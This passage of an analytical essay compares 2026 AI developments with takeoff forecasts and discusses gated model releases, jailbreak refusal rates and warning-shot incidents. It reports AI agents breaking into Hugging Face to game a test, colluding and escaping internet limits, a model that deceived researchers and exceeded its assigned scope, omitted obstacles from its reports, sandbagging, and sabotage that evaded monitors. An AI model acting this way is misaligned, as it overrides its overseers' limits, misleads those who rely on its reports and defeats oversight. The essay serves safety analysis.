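Yudkowsky gets a little credit for this, because he was tempted to bet against that curve and would have won. But he gave no figure of his own, and he had allowed for both stagnation and a leap.

Christiano's broader claim was that the value of AI would rise gradually instead of jumping from nothing. Starting in spring 2025, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $0.8 billion, $1.4 billion, $2.1 billion, $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion. This growth was very fast, but each quarter's revenue was a large fraction of the next quarter's. That fits his prediction of gradual improvement, though at a much faster rate than he guessed. Quarterly revenue is a weak test, however, because customers take time to sign contracts, so it could rise gradually even if a model improved overnight.

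Christiano's forecast of investment was more accurate. He and Yudkowsky discussed a world in which trillions of dollars had gone into AI before the end. At the time, Christiano estimated that yearly spending on AI research was about $10 billion. He seems to have meant trillions a year at one point and trillions in total at another. The four large companies' capital spending for 2025 and 2026 adds up to about $1.1 trillion, and Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, write of "trillions being poured into data centers, chips and computing capacity". Much of that is for buildings and equipment, not research, and yearly spending is still below a trillion. But his forecast of trillions in total has come true or nearly so, depending on which spending is counted.

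Some details also fit Christiano's predictions. He expected companies to bid up the price of scarce inputs. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, a German report on the share sale, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and this was the main reason it fell back into an operating loss. Christiano also expected soaring valuations to pay for research. Yudkowsky had asked whether they would exceed Bitcoin's, which he put at $1 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

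Revenue has so far fallen short of Christiano's forecast. He thought it would probably reach the trillions too, but OpenAI and Anthropic together make about $100 billion a year. Anthropic alone has committed to pay about $901 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $71 billion is due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the current rate. Investors are paying for revenue they expect later. Yudkowsky's view also fits poorly, because he had all but ruled out investment and revenue on the scale Christiano expected, and the investment has largely arrived.

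GPT-6 Astra was also the main product of the best-known AI company, built by methods that its rivals were also spending heavily on. Yudkowsky had expected the first dangerous system to be an odd research prototype, so this supports Christiano's view of which kind of system would become dangerous first. It leaves open which kind will be the most dangerous, because Astra can attack computers but hasn't shown that it could end the world.

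Yudkowsky has been right about output so far, since world growth has stayed on trend. He allowed that heavy spending on AI might add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output, which is about the size of the effect from data centres. His explanation was partly wrong, because he mostly blamed regulators and slow-moving institutions, but gains are also being lost in software, where almost nobody needs a permit to release an app. The slowness of large organisations, which he also mentioned, explains more of McKinsey's results than the law does.

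Normal growth in 2026 doesn't count against Christiano, however, because he never said when growth would speed up. He predicted only that it would reach 10% in some year before the end of the world, and that prediction is still open. Yudkowsky was too cautious about how far AI would spread. He could "perhaps" see neural networks being as common by 2035 as computers were in 1995 or 2005. About a billion people were online in 2005, and ChatGPT alone passed that number of users in 2026.

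Davidson forecast that AI would probably be adding at least $3 trillion a year to the economy before any system could disempower humanity, and this may be the next forecast to be properly tested. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about a thirtieth of that amount. Their revenue would pass $3 trillion in the middle of 2028 if it kept growing sixfold a year, or in the autumn of 2029 if it tripled each year. AI might add $3 trillion well before its developers earn that much, since customers keep part of the gain. But if a system able to take control arrived in 2027, AI would very probably still be adding less than $3 trillion a year.

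## Systems kept inside laboratories or released to few

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, hardly anyone outside the company could use it. Eight weeks later, OpenAI was selling another model with the same rating to developers and to subscribers on most of ChatGPT's paid plans (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). OpenAI suggested using it for work such as reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. Developers kept some models to themselves in 2026, but more often they sold a model and withheld its most dangerous abilities.

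### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April was the most restrictive. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the first time Anthropic had published a model card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) without also putting the model on sale. Access went to a consortium that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says access was limited so that companies and volunteers who maintain software that hundreds of millions of people rely on would have a chance to fix its flaws before attackers could find them.

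Anthropic then widened access in steps. It added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and by late November security teams and life scientists could apply to use the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Everyone else gets Claude Fable. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. In June, about two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its safety report on an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

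OpenAI sorts its users into tiers with different levels of access. In April it expanded an identity-checking programme to thousands of people who defend computer systems, and those in the top tier could use a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the full abilities. That group may grow, because OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

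Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first. In the same week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

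| Model | Existed inside the developer by | First access for chosen outsiders | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026 | none, but Fable 5 followed in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | early August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | within days, without advanced cyber abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | late September 2026 | none known | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | unknown | 30 September 2026 | not at launch |

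*The second column gives the latest date by which each model must have existed, so the real gaps may be longer. METR tested an early Mythos Preview in March.*

Where the dates are known, the gaps are short. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, describes tests of Astra from the previous few days, so at least four weeks passed between those tests and release. For Anthropic, about three months passed between METR's test of Mythos Preview and the report on Fable 5. Most firms take longer than that to adopt any new tool, so in 2026 a developer's decision to wait was a small part of the delay before ordinary firms used a new ability.

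### The same model with its dangerous abilities blocked

These arrangements make it hard to say whether a dangerous system is "deployed". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Yet OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted cybersecurity work. Anyone who judged the models by what most customers could do with them would wrongly conclude that the new one was less capable at cybersecurity.

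The restrictions also have to work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that looks for misuse and stricter limits on suspicious accounts. Still, a model that refuses most of these requests has the ability, and some users may find a way to use it.

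Anthropic's public model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. The public model was therefore at least as capable in this area as the restricted one, and only its safeguards kept ordinary customers from using that capability.

Whether the most dangerous systems are widely deployed depends on whether one means the models or their dangerous abilities. By late 2026 a great many people could use models that OpenAI rated Critical, but few could use the abilities that led to that rating. This affects the benefits that people expect from early deployment. An accountant whose AI reads invoices will find out how it misreads them but will learn nothing about how it attacks computers, because only the developer and vetted users get practice with that.

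### Work that outsiders can't see

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND report of April 2026, note that Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions of takeoff can diverge if capability rises quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the resulting systems. A takeoff would then be under way by Bostrom's definition before it appeared in the output figures that Christiano uses. Outsiders would also see little of what was happening until a developer released something.

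Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. It has also reported about 30,000 agents running at once. If they ran around the clock, they would work as many hours a week as 126,000 people with 40-hour jobs. An agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's, and some agents presumably repeat each other's work or wait for results. But a survey of whether firms use AI would count Anthropic as one firm, regardless of how many agents it runs.

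Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should rethink any scenario in which powerful AI is still far off. If the share of work that AI leads at Anthropic kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass half in February 2027. That is a crude projection from two self-reported figures, and leading work isn't quite the same as automating it. More automation may also be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. The best evidence would be the laboratories' internal records, which are not published.

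OpenAI has a threshold for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help make AI systems better. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying externally that met the "High" level. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier.

The faster AI improves, the further the public falls behind when developers keep new models internal for a given length of time. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, an internal model three months ahead of public ones can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, the same three months would mean tasks eight times as long.

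Gan lists four proposals from the AI Futures Project for slowing AI down. One would require laboratories to do their AI research with older models, nine months old in the project's example. Customers could then be using a newer model than the laboratory's own researchers, reversing the usual order, and people outside the laboratory would have months to find the model's faults before researchers used it to help build its successor. Enforcing the rule would require someone to check which models the researchers were using.

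OpenAI has adopted a milder version of this caution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a restricted period before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. The company decides for itself when each stage ends. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules.

### How long withheld abilities stay exclusive

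Withholding a model doesn't stop other developers from catching up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, an open model matching Mythos Preview's general ability was due around August 2026, and one matching GPT-6 Astra's is due around January 2027.

Those dates are rough because the four-month lag is an estimate for general ability, and open models could be further behind or closer in computer attacks. Astra also existed for at least four weeks before its release, so if the lag starts at release, open models would match it about five months after OpenAI first tested it.

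Once somebody publishes a model's weights, users can strip out the safeguards, and not even a government can recall copies already on thousands of computers. A developer can still withdraw access to a closed model. In 2026, customers lost access to Mythos 5 for a time because of American export controls, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations once the government approved.

Withholding a model gives defenders more time. If organisations with early access fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws in their software every week, to take an invented rate, about a sixth of the flaws would be left after four months. Those organisations would be safer, but this would do little for a small hospital running old software that it never updates.

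But four months makes almost no difference to how widely firms use AI. On the adoption curve used earlier for American firms, the share would rise from 22% to about 24%. Withholding a dangerous system doesn't lengthen the deployment window either, since the system already exists, but it does delay the date when many people could misuse it.

Keeping a model private might also delay competitors. Developers can improve a model by training it on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. They can't do this with a model they can't access, so their lag could grow beyond four months. According to thezvi, OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

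The same lag also leaves open models further behind when growth is faster. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, open models are one doubling behind. If it doubled every month, they would be four doublings behind, a factor of 16 in task length, unless their developers also sped up. Those developers might speed up by using AI for their own research, but their AI would be weaker and they would probably have fewer chips to run it on. Open models are therefore a good reason to expect abilities to spread quickly in a gradual takeoff, but a weaker reason to expect it in a sudden one.

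### Harm before release

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR, which thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

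On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had got into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. That month OpenAI said that its agents had probed US government websites, and on 20 September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access.

None of these incidents required a release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the danger came from an internal test without those safeguards, and keeping the model from the public would not have helped.

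Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between "state" risk, which builds up for as long as a model of a given ability is in use, and "step" risk, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Limiting a release to 50 organisations reduces the state risk from outsiders. It doesn't change the step risk, and the developer's own agents still add to the state risk every day they run.

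The incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, and agents that pursue a better test score are much less alarming than agents that pursue power. But the incidents weaken any argument that society will be safe until businesses adopt AI widely.

### Whether the warnings helped

The warnings in the summer of 2026 are a first test of whether people learn from warning shots. The test is imperfect because the warnings came from testing and training inside laboratories. They show that people can get warnings before a catastrophe, but not that wide use produces them.

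Hugging Face, an outside company, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have heard about it much later or not at all.

The developers reacted within weeks. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. It also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. This is close to what people who expect useful warnings had hoped for, since one model's failure led to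 a better result from the next.

The improvement was less reliable than it looked. The agent that got around its internet limits on 20 September did so after OpenAI had introduced its stricter controls. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model with a perfect score on the new test, then fell short of what OpenAI wanted on "staying within scope and authorization". On 9 September, OpenAI had added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

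Late in September OpenAI paused training and most other work with tools for its most capable models. It resumed after cutting off their internet access, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, between two and seven weeks after the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra had been due. Part of the complaint about GPT-6.1 was how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 may be better in this respect, but Infobae notes that it is more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had, to leave out obstacles it ran into.

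The political response was quick too, but mostly voluntary. Employees of AI companies wrote a letter. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace its progress and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September, but the accord that the White House and six technology companies reached on 29 September has no legal force. It covers internal controls and outside auditors.

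The embedded evaluators may be the most useful of these measures, because they could see internal work that surveys and sales figures don't cover. Amodei had also proposed that companies coordinate on pace, but Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The warnings may have delayed new models, but companies continued to announce and release them. Google announced Argon the day after the accord, OpenAI released Terra in October and GPT-6.2 in November, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by late November.

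The warnings changed how developers train and test their models, and delayed some work by weeks. They did not produce binding federal limits in the United States by early October, or prevent similar failures. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive gradually over ten years can find this encouraging, because the companies would have many more chances to learn. If the most dangerous systems are only a year or two away, delays of a few weeks and voluntary promises seem inadequate.

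Later warnings may also be harder to get. Yudkowsky fears an AI that does nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't behave that way, but in OpenAI's tests, Astra could underperform undetected when researchers instructed it to, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. thezvi concludes that monitoring a model's written reasoning has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, though for now it can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

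Good test results are less informative if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and an unsafe one passes half the time. A pass then doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the unsafe model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises those odds by only about 5%.
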